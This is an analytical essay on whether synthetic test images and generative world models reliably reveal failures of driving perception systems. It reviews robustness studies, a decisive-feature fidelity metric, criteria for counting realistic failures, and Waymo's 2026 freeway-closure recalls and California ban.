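Manufacturers can also collect the necessary samples gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company first releases a few vehicles under tight limits and expands as evidence of safe operation accumulates. For the sign classifier, the first cars could run it in the background without showing its output to the driver. After 10,000 randomly selected encounters without an error, the manufacturer could claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 for the roads and seasons in which those cars had driven.

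## Where synthetic test images misrepresent deployment

A manufacturer can use the error rate on generated images of rain to estimate failures in real rain only if the classifier fails about equally often on both. Researchers call the mismatch between synthetic and real images the reality gap. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026) uses the term for the drop in performance when a model trained on synthetic images is deployed in the real world. Testers usually do the reverse, showing synthetic images to a model trained on photographs. The gap can make their tests too harsh or too lenient.

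A tester can look for the gap between synthetic test images and deployment in a model's scores, in the parts of an image that determine the model's output, and in the kinds of failure that occur.

### Do the scores agree?

Early evidence on whether synthetic test images represent deployment was discouraging. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions used existing photographs altered with, for example, noise, blur or simulated fog. The natural conditions used unaltered photographs from other sources, including ImageNetV2, a test set that Recht and colleagues built to match ImageNet.

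Taori and colleagues wanted to measure robustness separately from accuracy. Suppose one model gets 80 per cent of the standard test images and 75 per cent of the new ones right, while another gets 90 and 76 per cent right. The more accurate model still scores higher on the new images, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. To allow for this, they took 78 models whose developers had used no special technique for robustness, and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is

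ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard images and acc₂ its accuracy on the new ones. The value is zero if the model does exactly as well on the new images as its standard accuracy predicts.

Effective robustness to synthetic damage poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A few kinds of damage, such as changes in brightness, were more predictive, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to new photographs.

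These figures describe models from 2020 or earlier, and on ImageNetV2 those models deviated so little from the curve that a synthetic test had little to predict. The ordinary models lay almost exactly on it. Among the more accurate models, the robust ones that Taori and colleagues single out were only 1.1 to 2.1 points above it.

A year later, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) replied in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that the choice of damage matters. They trained copies of one network on images with different kinds of damage, and counted two kinds, such as noise and blur, as overlapping if the copy trained on each also coped well with the other. They used these overlaps to sort 40 kinds of damage into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions.

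They then built many balanced test sets, each with three kinds of damage from every group. For 21 models, they compared the loss of accuracy on these sets with the loss on five sets of natural images. The average correlation was 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C, the standard collection of damaged images, and 0.650 for ImageNet-P, a related collection of slightly altered image sequences. Among test sets with 12 kinds of damage, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as some groups came to dominate. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had higher correlations (0.857 and 0.920) than the balanced sets (0.785).

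The modest improvement over ImageNet-C can't explain most of the disagreement with Taori and colleagues. Both groups compared standard image corruptions with ImageNetV2, but Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24. The likely reason is that Laugros and colleagues measured the plain loss of accuracy, while Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness. More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy on both kinds of image, so differences in accuracy alone can produce a correlation, and effective robustness is designed to remove this influence. Laugros and colleagues state that their models had comparable accuracy on ordinary images, but this is hard to reconcile with a set that runs from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on extra data.

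### Snow, fog and night in street scenes

More recent evidence comes from semantic segmentation, a task closer to driving, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They tested the models on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of synthetic damage and on ACDC, a collection of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

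The score was mean intersection over union. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region divided by the number in either, and the score is the average over the classes. The table shows how strongly the models' scores on synthetic images correlated with their scores on real ones.

| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
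| Average of all 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between models that a straight-line prediction accounts for, is about 75 per cent for snow but only about 12 per cent for fog. A tester who used synthetic fog to choose the most fog-resistant model could therefore easily choose badly.

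How realistic a synthetic corruption looked to people was an unreliable guide to how well it predicted performance. Synthetic snow predicted performance well although it looks different from real snow. Synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption lightens an image and imitates neither darkness nor headlight glare.

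Agnihotri and colleagues, like Laugros and colleagues, did not correct for ordinary accuracy. Strong models tend to score well on everything, which probably accounts for part of the 0.759. But general quality can't easily explain why snow did so much better than fog, because the same models were tested on both.

The three studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. Taori and colleagues tested whether performance on synthetically damaged images predicts robustness beyond what accuracy already predicts, using clear new photographs with no particular weather. Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether models that score higher on damaged street scenes also score higher in real bad weather. A tester interested in snow should give more weight to the result for snow than to any average.

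### Why a good ranking may not give a failure rate

A strong correlation across models between synthetic and real error rates does not show that the two rates are close. Suppose four sign classifiers misread 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent of signs in synthetic snow, and 6, 9, 12 and 15 per cent in real snow. The correlation is perfect, because the real rate is always 3 points more than three times the synthetic rate. A manufacturer using the synthetic results to choose between the four would pick the right one. But if it gave 1 per cent as that classifier's failure rate in snow, it would understate the real rate by a factor of six.

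ImageNetV2 is a real case of this kind. All 78 standard models that Taori and colleagues tested scored lower on it than on the original ImageNet test set, but their ranking hardly changed.

The manufacturer could correct for the difference if it knew the line that connects the two rates. To find the line, it would need labelled photographs of signs in real snow and results from several earlier classifiers. It would also have to assume that the new classifier follows the same line, though Taori and colleagues found exceptions, mainly among models trained on far more data. With those photographs, however, it could test the new classifier directly. Synthetic snow would then be useful mainly for comparing versions cheaply during development.

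Agnihotri and colleagues limit their main conclusion to comparisons between models, which they call "relative analysis". But they also write that researchers don't need to photograph changed conditions, because synthetic damage is a reliable proxy. Their correlations don't support the second claim when the goal is to measure a particular model's failure rate.

### Decisive-feature fidelity

A model may give the same output for a photograph and its synthetic copy, but for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that steers 20 degrees to the left in both versions of a scene, reacting to a pedestrian in the real image and to a road sign in the synthetic one. A tester who saw only the steering angles would think the synthetic scene was a good substitute for the real one. If the tester then moved the pedestrian in the synthetic scene, the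 car's response would reveal little about how it would respond in the real one.

Fidelity is how similarly a model treats a synthetic image and the matching real one. Existing measures compare the images' pixels, the model's internal features, its outputs, or only the outputs that affect safety. But a model can produce the same output for both images for different reasons. Comparing all the internal features doesn't solve this, because many of them have little influence on the output. Safaei and colleagues therefore proposed decisive-feature fidelity (DFF), which compares only the parts of each image that determine the output.

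A later study by much the same group, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, calculates DFF as follows:

1. Run the model on an image and summarise its output as one number, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel belongs to the drivable road.
2. Change the pixels gradually to push this number up or down by 0.1, with a penalty for large or speckled changes.
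3. Of all the versions that achieve at least 80 per cent of the intended shift, keep the one that differs least from the original.
4. Record how much each pixel had to change, averaged over the three colour channels. This gives a map M of the decisive evidence.
5. Average the map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and do the same for the other image in the pair.

The result is

DFF = (1/256) × Σ (M(x_r)ₚ − M(x_s)ₚ)²,

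where x_r is the real image, x_s is the synthetic one, and the sum runs over the 256 cells p. Despite the name, DFF is a distance, so a lower value means closer agreement. The scale differs between models, and testers should compare values only within one model.

For a road-sign classifier, the map should concentrate on the digits. If it covers the digits in the photograph but the edge of the disc in the synthetic copy, DFF will be high even though the classifier outputs 50 for both images.

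DFF needs a matching real image, so a tester can use it for a synthetic copy of a photographed scene, but not directly for a sign that a text-to-image model generated from scratch. Safaei and colleagues also advise against requiring a close match when testers have changed a scene on purpose, for example by adding snow or moving a pedestrian. They suggest checking instead whether the evidence stays stable as the tester varies the scene.

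### Same output, different evidence

In the later study, Safaei and colleagues examined whether models tend to use the same evidence in real and synthetic images that look alike or produce similar outputs. They used 96 pairs of images from KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-rendered copy that follows the same camera path frame by frame. They trained ten image generators to reproduce the renderings, then gave the real and generated images to three models with fixed weights. One model predicts the steering angle, another marks the drivable road, and the third marks lane lines.

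If matching outputs reliably indicated matching evidence, output agreement and DFF would have a strong negative correlation. The table gives the rank correlations. The main set comes from three scenes, and the held-out set has 60 pairs from two scenes the generators had not trained on.

| Model | Main scenes | Held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Drivable road | −0.14 | −0.05 |
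| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 |

All the correlations are weak. The one for steering in the main scenes has the wrong sign, since images that preserved the steering angle better showed slightly less similar evidence. A learned measure of visual similarity was no more informative, with correlations of at most 0.22 in either direction. The best result for appearance was a correlation of −0.41 on the drivable road in the held-out scenes, where images that looked more like their targets had more similar evidence.

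Safaei and colleagues also found that in 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8 per cent), the generated image scored relatively well on appearance and output but relatively badly on evidence. The expected share would be 13.5 per cent if evidence scores were unrelated to the appearance and output scores. Images that did well on appearance and output were therefore no less likely than the others to have mismatched evidence, so a tester could not have used those scores to screen out the problem.

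Such weak correlations could also mean that DFF measures nothing useful. Safaei and colleagues checked this by training two altered copies of the steering model on images with a small patch in the corner. For one copy, the brightness of the patch revealed the correct steering angle, and the road did not. For the other, the patch carried no information, so the copy had to keep using the road. On 60 test images, both copies' outputs agreed equally well with the original model's. But DFF was about twice as high for the copy that used the patch, and its map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance. DFF can therefore detect a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar experiment did not work for the other two models.

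The generated images often failed to preserve model outputs. Average output agreement, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable road and 0.12 for lane lines. The results may therefore be weak evidence about generators that reproduce a model's outputs closely. Three of the ten generators also produced visibly poor images, but excluding them did not strengthen the expected relationship.

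DFF also depends on how testers find the decisive evidence. Safaei and colleagues repeated the calculation with a simpler method that measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The two versions of DFF agreed well for the drivable road, with a correlation of 0.87, but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). Output agreement was a poor predictor of DFF with either method. However, noise weakens correlations, so noise in DFF may explain some of the apparent disconnection between output and evidence.

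When Safaei and colleagues sorted the evidence by type of object, they found that poles, traffic lights and vegetation had less influence on the models in the generated images than in the real ones. The estimate for traffic lights is uncertain because they fill only a few cells of the grid. But if small roadside objects, including road signs, matter less to a model in synthetic scenes, tests on those scenes could miss failures that involve them.

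### An attempt to improve the generators

If DFF reveals a mismatch, developers could in principle use it to train better generators. In the earlier study, Safaei and colleagues trained a small network to adjust a generator's settings, such as contrast and guidance strength. On 425 held-out pairs, the adjusted images matched the real ones better in both appearance and decisive evidence, and output agreement did not fall.

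The later study did not reproduce this. Nine of its ten generators received extra feedback during training: three received output agreement, three DFF, and three a version of DFF sorted by type of object. None had significantly better evidence scores than the tenth, which had learned only to reproduce its target images. With 96 pairs, the study could have missed a small improvement. Because the later study both retrained the whole generator and used a stricter protocol, nobody yet knows why the two studies' results differed.

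Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to the benchmark, generators and three models they tested. They make no claim about changes over time, other sensors or the car's planning, and they don't treat a low DFF as evidence of safety. They suggest using a high DFF as a reason to inspect or reject a synthetic scene. A low DFF removes only one reason to doubt the scene. The check takes about one second per image and model on a single graphics processor.

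### Generative world models as test tools

The studies so far used single images, but a driving or robot program acts on camera images, and its actions change the images that follow. A generative world model can imitate this loop. It is trained to predict the next camera image from earlier images and the chosen action. The program under test responds to each predicted image with another action, which the model uses to predict the next image. Testers can watch whole failures develop without building a detailed simulator or risking hardware.

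In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined whether failures in world models match those in the environment the models imitate. The benchmark tests robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In the main experiment, they ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times each, in a conventional simulator called RoboTwin. They then ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven world models. The main results therefore compare world models with another simulator, not with reality, although the benchmark also includes two tasks on a real humanoid robot.

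DW05, the world model that best predicted which policies succeed, had an average correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's success rates. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the stages at which the policies failed, such as grasping or placing an object, its correlation fell to 0.052. Chance differences between runs can't explain this drop, because repeating the runs in RoboTwin gave correlations of 0.942 for success and 0.903 for the stage of failure.

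In one task, a robot has to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of its runs in RoboTwin, and while placing it in 16 per cent. In the world model DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6 per cent of runs and while placing it in 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing when the main problem was grasping.

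World models were also poor at showing where success turns into failure. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized objects in small steps and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They measured the rates again with fresh runs, which guards against the kind of bias from noisy selection that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNetV2. In one pair, a policy's success rate at handling a bottle fell from 100 per cent to zero when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Of the seven world models, two showed a fall of only 20 percentage points, one showed no change, and four showed an improvement.

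Across all pairs and models, 95 per cent of the comparisons understated the size of the change. This is partly due to the design, because a fall from 100 per cent to zero can't be overstated. But the world models often got the direction of the change wrong too. For changes in an object's orientation, the best world model identified the harder condition in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent for repeated runs in RoboTwin.

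These results concern robot arms, and a road-sign classifier has no stages of grasping and placing. Still, a tester might use a world model to find the angle or distance at which a car starts to misread a sign. If world models of driving have the same weakness, the tester could find the wrong angle, or wrongly conclude that the car reads the sign correctly from every angle.

### Failures that the simulator causes

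A synthetic test can also report failures that the system under test did not cause. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to count these in driving simulation. It separates what the tester requested, what the simulator produced, and what counts as valid evidence. For example, a tester may ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only vehicles. A simulated car may also make an emergency stop because two pieces of the road map don't connect.

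Cui and colleagues applied these categories to 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. They classed 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid but without a confirmed failure, and 690, more than half, as artefacts of the simulation. The artefacts all appear to have been cases of hard braking, since the number of valid failures matches the number of collisions.

The mix of valid failures and artefacts depended heavily on how events were chosen for closer study. When Cui and colleagues picked 100 events to cover as many kinds of situation as possible, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Picking the riskiest events gave 100 valid failures and no artefacts, but covered far fewer kinds of situation. Their own method, which weighs coverage, risk and signs of artefacts together, gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with almost as much coverage as the broadest selection. This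 last result is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the method penalises events already marked as likely artefacts and Cui and colleagues then judged it by the number of artefacts it selected.

Its value thus depends on the labels, which are uncertain. In a check of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41 per cent of cases. Most disagreements were about whether one failure duplicated another, and none were about which events were artefacts. However, the researchers carried out the check themselves.

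Cui and colleagues also ran two driving programs in DriveArena, a simulator in which a generative model called WorldDreamer draws the camera images. Of 360 requested runs, 304 produced complete records and 56 only partial ones. At 5 seconds, 174 of 180 runs were complete, compared with 130 of 180 at 7.5 seconds. In one group of partial runs, the driving program produced no responses, and a careless tester might have counted these runs as driving failures. Cui and colleagues present the figures only as a measure of how often the simulator delivers a usable run, not as evidence about the safety of either program or the realism of the images.

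*WorldFailBench* covers errors in which real weaknesses disappear or move to another stage, while *WM-Cov* covers errors in which weaknesses appear that the tested program doesn't have. A tester who compared only the total number of failures could miss both kinds of error, because they partly cancel out.

### Separable images with related errors

Despite these problems, errors on synthetic images can still be informative. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. They used a captioning model to describe each photograph and four recent image generators to make new pictures from the descriptions, so the real and synthetic pictures had roughly the same content.

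A classifier trained to tell real from synthetic pictures did so with very high accuracy for every generator, even though many of the generated pictures look like photographs to a person. This suggests that the two sets hardly overlap. If so, good performance on synthetic images doesn't guarantee good performance on real ones. Odunlami and colleagues demonstrated the worst case by training models on correctly labelled synthetic images and real images with inverted labels. Error rates were as low as 0.5 per cent on synthetic images and as high as 99.25 per cent on real ones, a problem that no test using only synthetic images would have revealed.

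Ordinary training would almost certainly not produce such a model. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 network designs on synthetic images in the normal way, and found that designs that made more errors on synthetic images usually made more errors on real ones too. For the best generator, Qwen-Image, a linear fit using synthetic error explained 92 per cent of the variation in real error. Because the synthetic and real images were so easy to tell apart, Odunlami and colleagues attribute this relationship to the networks, which tend to treat similar images similarly.

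They also prove a guarantee that makes this idea precise. If a network assigns high confidence to its answer on a synthetic image, and its output can't change too quickly as the image changes, its answer must stay the same for every image within some distance. If the correct answer can't change too quickly either, a right answer on the synthetic image carries over to real images nearby. The network's extra error on real images is then at most the probability that a real image lies outside all of these neighbourhoods. A tester would struggle to apply the guarantee, because nobody knows how quickly the correct answer changes between one road-sign image and another.

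The 90 networks were trained only on synthetic images, whereas a carmaker's classifier is usually trained on photographs, so the relationship could be weaker or stronger for that classifier. The relationship also holds between network designs, so it has the same limit as the correlations for snow and fog. The synthetic error indicates the direction of the real error but not its size.

### What synthetic images tend to leave out

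Hofmeijer and colleagues trace the reality gap to differences between synthetic and real images in object appearance, surroundings, sensor, background complexity and scene composition. People often can't see these differences easily, so a more realistic-looking image isn't necessarily a better test.

In a car, light from a road sign passes through the windscreen and a lens onto a sensor, and software then adjusts the exposure, reduces noise and compresses the image. Each step leaves traces that depend on the particular camera. For instance, an electronic speed limit sign may flicker in ways that only a camera records, so that part of a digit is missing from a frame. A text-to-image model generates a picture without any of these steps, and its output usually reflects the mix of cameras used for its training images. Hofmeijer and colleagues also report that synthetic images tend to vary less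 than real ones in their finest detail, probably because their textures are less varied. Testers can add simulated blur and noise, but the results for fog show that a simulated effect may not influence a model as the real one does.

Real scenes are also more cluttered than synthetic ones. A sign may stand behind a branch, next to an advertisement, or on a pole with two other signs, and the program that crops it from the frame may cut off an edge. A prompt for "a speed limit 50 sign" will more often produce one complete sign near the middle of the picture. Vendrow and colleagues' generator similarly produced plates without food. Testers can include a branch or a second sign in the prompt, but only if they think of it.

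Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which adding variation to synthetic training images helped more than making them more realistic. They also note that adding even a few real images often improves a model substantially. Nobody is sure why, but possible reasons include errors in simulating the sensor or the scene, and patterns that occur only in synthetic images. Either could also distort a test that uses synthetic images.

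Most synthetic test images also show a single moment. On the road, a classifier sees the same sign in many successive frames, and its answer can change between frames that look almost identical to a person. Taori and colleagues tested for this by scoring each model on the worst of about 20 neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks did better than expected from their single-frame accuracy, by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos. But the training also made them less accurate in general, and their worst-frame accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without it. Unrelated synthetic images can't show whether a misreading lasts for one frame or for the whole approach to the sign.

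Slower changes are even harder to include in synthetic images. Lenses get dirty, signs fade, and countries introduce new sign designs, sometimes years after the generator's training images were taken. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that some real variation may be impossible to predict, and that developers may never completely close the gap between synthetic and real images.

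## Which failures count as realistic

Suppose people read a generated image as a 50 sign, the classifier seems to treat it as it would a photograph, and it outputs 80. The manufacturer still has to decide whether this error is evidence about safety on the road. One candidate test counts it as a realistic operational failure if it meets six conditions:

1. The input falls within the ODD, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system.
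2. The image is valid, so a person who knows the domain can confidently label it.
3. The expected label is correct.
4. The input could reach the sensor.
5. This kind of input has a non-negligible chance of occurring in use.
6. The error leads to harm at the level of the whole system.

Taken literally, the test would exclude some failures that clearly matter, including the ones that led California to bar Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways in November 2026.

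### Reasons and objections

The ODD condition protects manufacturers from open-ended testing demands. A company that sells cars only in Europe has little reason to spend its testing budget on Chinese signs. But the company also defines the ODD, so it could remove an embarrassing failure from the count by narrowing the ODD on paper while its customers kept driving in the excluded conditions. A fairer condition would cover any input that the system accepts in operation, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to.

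The candidate test requires a valid image and a correct label because otherwise there is no right answer to compare with the classifier's output. However, cameras on real roads also film signs that nobody can read. If fog hides the digits on a speed limit sign and the classifier confidently outputs 80, the car may act on it. The candidate test does not count this error because the image is invalid, even though the system should have reported no reading. For a system that can decline to answer, the test should include such images with "no reading" as the expected label.

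An image that no camera could record can't cause an accident, so there is a case for requiring that the input could reach the sensor. But an impossible image can expose a weakness that also affects possible ones. For example, unrealistic synthetic snow helped predict which models would cope with real snow. When a model fails on an unrealistic image, the tester should therefore look for a realistic one that causes the same error, and set the finding aside only if that search fails.

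The probability condition keeps developers from spending time on errors that customers would almost never encounter. It is also the easiest condition to abuse, because a manufacturer could make almost any failure look negligible by describing it narrowly enough. Any exact image has practically no chance of recurring, so someone has to define a kind of image and estimate the probability of that kind. The same failure could be described as involving "a partly covered sign," which is common, or "a 50 sign with a pigeon on its left edge at dusk," which is very rare.

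Small probabilities also add up over a fleet. If a million cars each pass 100 signs a day, an error that occurs once in ten million signs happens ten times a day.

The last condition, harm, is included because many misreadings hurt nobody. The car's map may correct the error, or the driver may notice it. But a team that tests only the classifier often can't know what the rest of the car will do, and another team may later remove the map. Safety tests are also meant to find failures before they cause harm. "Could lead to harm" is therefore a better wording, although someone then has to judge how likely the harm is.

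### Who would weaken which condition

Software testers usually check only an input's validity and its label, as Riccio and Tonella do. They can defend this on practical grounds, because their job is to find faults and developers can repair a fault without knowing how often it will matter.

Reliability engineers would also consider how probable an input is, as Zhao and colleagues do with their operational adversarial examples. Because nobody can estimate the probability of every image, they propose estimating it for a small region of similar inputs and, within that region, using a measured score for how natural each image looks. Realism then substitutes for probability only among images that are already close to each other.

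Safety engineers care about harm and would let a severe outcome make up for a low probability. The expected number of injuries a year from one kind of error is

H = N × e × h,

where N is the number of signs the fleet passes in a year, e is the share of those encounters that produce the error, and h is the chance that the error injures someone. The fleet of a million cars passes 36.5 billion signs a year. Suppose its classifier reads 50 as 60 once in a thousand signs, and one such error in a billion injures someone. That gives about 0.04 injuries a year. Suppose it also misses a "no entry" sign once in ten million signs passed, and one such error in a thousand injures someone. That gives about 3.7 injuries a year, a hundred times as many.

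A tester who first excluded everything rarer than one in a million would have missed the more dangerous error. This is a good reason to combine the last two conditions into one estimate instead of setting a cut-off for each. The figures for h are very uncertain, though, and a small change in an assumed chance of injury can reverse the ranking.

Security researchers object to using natural frequency at all, because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a pattern of black and white patches makes the classifier read 30 as 80, and dirt or peeling paint would produce that pattern on one sign in a billion. Someone who sticks the patches on a sign that 20,000 cars pass each day creates 20,000 encounters a day, though a log recorded before the attack would contain none.

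Zhao and colleagues exclude attackers, which is reasonable for estimating ordinary reliability. But the manufacturer would need a separate argument about attacks to show that the car is safe.

Such an argument still has to limit what the attacker can do. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) criticises earlier work for assuming abilities that attackers lack in many settings, such as direct control of an image's pixels. It proposes checking a model against attackers with specified abilities, such as changing an image's brightness or contrast, rotating it or blurring it. A vandal with tape can alter the sign but can't directly set individual pixel values. Someone who can has probably broken into the car's computer, and could do more damage there than changing one speed limit.

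Whether an attack meets the probability condition therefore depends on the attacker's effort and motive. An attacker who wants cars to ignore a speed limit could also steal the sign. The patches are a more serious threat than theft if people overlook them, since drivers and road crews would notice a missing sign sooner.

### The human-reference requirement

None of these groups has a natural limit on how much fog, blur or noise a classifier should tolerate. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers ask models to be robust to "small" changes without systematically defining "small". They proposed basing the limit on studies of human perception, and demonstrated the idea on an object detector.

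Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, developed this into a requirement that engineers can check automatically: if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's. The method has four steps:

1. Take descriptions of hazardous situations, identify the change in the scene, and match it to an image transformation. Mist on the lens might become blur, for example.
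2. Show people images with the transformation at different strengths, and find the range over which their performance does not drop.
3. Require the model's performance to hold up over the same range. One version of the requirement concerns correct answers. Another asks the model to keep giving the answer it gave for the unaltered image.
4. Transform many test images within that range, run the model on them, and check whether it meets the requirement.

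The 2022 study collected data from about 2,000 people on eight transformations and applied the requirements to 13 trained image classifiers. It found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

An ordinary benchmark can miss such a gap. Suppose two sign classifiers both correctly classify 95 per cent of clear images, and a tester blurs the images at five strengths. People can still recognise the signs at the three mildest strengths but not at the other two.

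| Classifier | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 40 | 25 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 70 |

Classifiers A and B get the same score on a benchmark that averages over all five strengths. But only A meets the human-reference requirement, because B gets worse on images that people can still read. B's better results at the two highest strengths may be useful, but they don't make up for its errors at lower ones.

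The requirement gives the validity condition a measured limit. It doesn't replace the probability condition, since people may cope well with a kind of blur that no car's camera will produce. The requirement can also be too lenient. If neither people nor the classifier can read a sign in heavy rain, the classifier has met the requirement, but the car may still be going too fast. A car with several sensors could reasonably be held to a higher standard than human eyesight.

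In other respects, the standard may be too strict. Drivers also use the street around a sign to guess the speed limit, while the classifier gets only a cropped picture. A fair experiment would give people the same crop and a similarly short time to answer. Even then, individuals can differ widely from the average, so the tester has to decide whose eyesight to use as the standard.

### Four hard cases

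A search program shifts each of the 12,288 numbers in a small colour image up or down by two brightness levels out of 255, and the classifier's answer changes from 50 to 80. The image is valid, its label is correct, and people see no difference. But the exact pattern fails the probability condition, because the chance that a camera's own noise would shift every number in the same direction as the program did is about one in 2^12,288.

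A model that fails on one specially chosen noise pattern may also fail on ordinary camera noise. A tester can measure how noisy the real camera is, add thousands of random patterns of that strength to photographs, and count the errors. If one pattern in a thousand changes the answer, customers will meet such errors regularly. If none does in 100,000 tries, the failure matters mainly when an attacker has access to the image data. The human-reference requirement would probably lead to the same conclusion, because it concerns performance over many transformed images, which one specially chosen pattern would hardly affect.

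Generators that search for the boundary between two classes can produce a vehicle that is half car and half truck. Even if people can't decide which it is, they may all agree that it is a vehicle. If the classifier outputs "bird", it is wrong under either label, so the tester can count the failure.

A label needs to be only as precise as the decision that depends on it. An automatic braking system that stops for both cars and trucks doesn't need to tell them apart, but a toll system that charges trucks more does. Large pickups and other ambiguous vehicles are common enough on toll roads that someone should write down their class before testing starts.

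If people can still read a 30 sign after someone sprays paint across its rim, a classifier that outputs 80 has failed by every standard discussed here. Graffiti is common enough to meet the probability condition, though a manufacturer might try to exclude damaged signs from its ODD.

In a harder version, black tape closes the left side of the 3, so anyone who sees only the cropped picture reads 80, as does the classifier. The picture's correct label is now 80, but the legal limit is still 30. Testing on cropped signs would not reveal this failure, because the classifier labels the picture correctly and the error is in the system as a whole. A driver might realise that a limit of 80 makes no sense next to a school, and a car could make the same check with its map.

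Read literally, the candidate test excludes every error made by a vehicle that keeps driving outside its operational design domain. This is wrong because the vehicle first failed by not stopping or handing over control. A tester should count that failure even if the classifier was never meant to handle the scene.

Operators do redraw these limits after failures. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, and as a temporary measure the company had tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps. This was a sensible precaution, but if a car later drove into a flood in weather that the new limits excluded, the literal test would no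 longer count the error, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes are a useful test of the conditions because they happened on public roads and led two regulators to act. They began well before the ban. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

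Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and decided in June to issue a recall, which for a driverless fleet mostly means a software update. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more help from remote staff. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

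The problem returned in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes NHTSA's report on a later recall (26E086), which covers at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that were coned off for construction.

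The three later entries show that the update did not fully solve the problem, but they are weaker evidence about whether the cars had become better at recognising closures. "Reduce exposure" could mean only that the software steered cars away from known closures, which would not have helped with a closure missing from the company's records.

The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three entries that prompted the ban to 5 November, before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts them in the previous week, which fits 9 November better. Even if the Associated Press is right about those cars, the recall report, as Wilkins describes it, still includes three entries that happened after the update.

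California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV's spokesperson told KQED that the cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present, despite restrictions and fixes after the May incidents. The order also followed an incident in which a car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

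On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that an update for the intersection problem was complete on 6 November. The closed-lane recall still had no final remedy at the end of the month.

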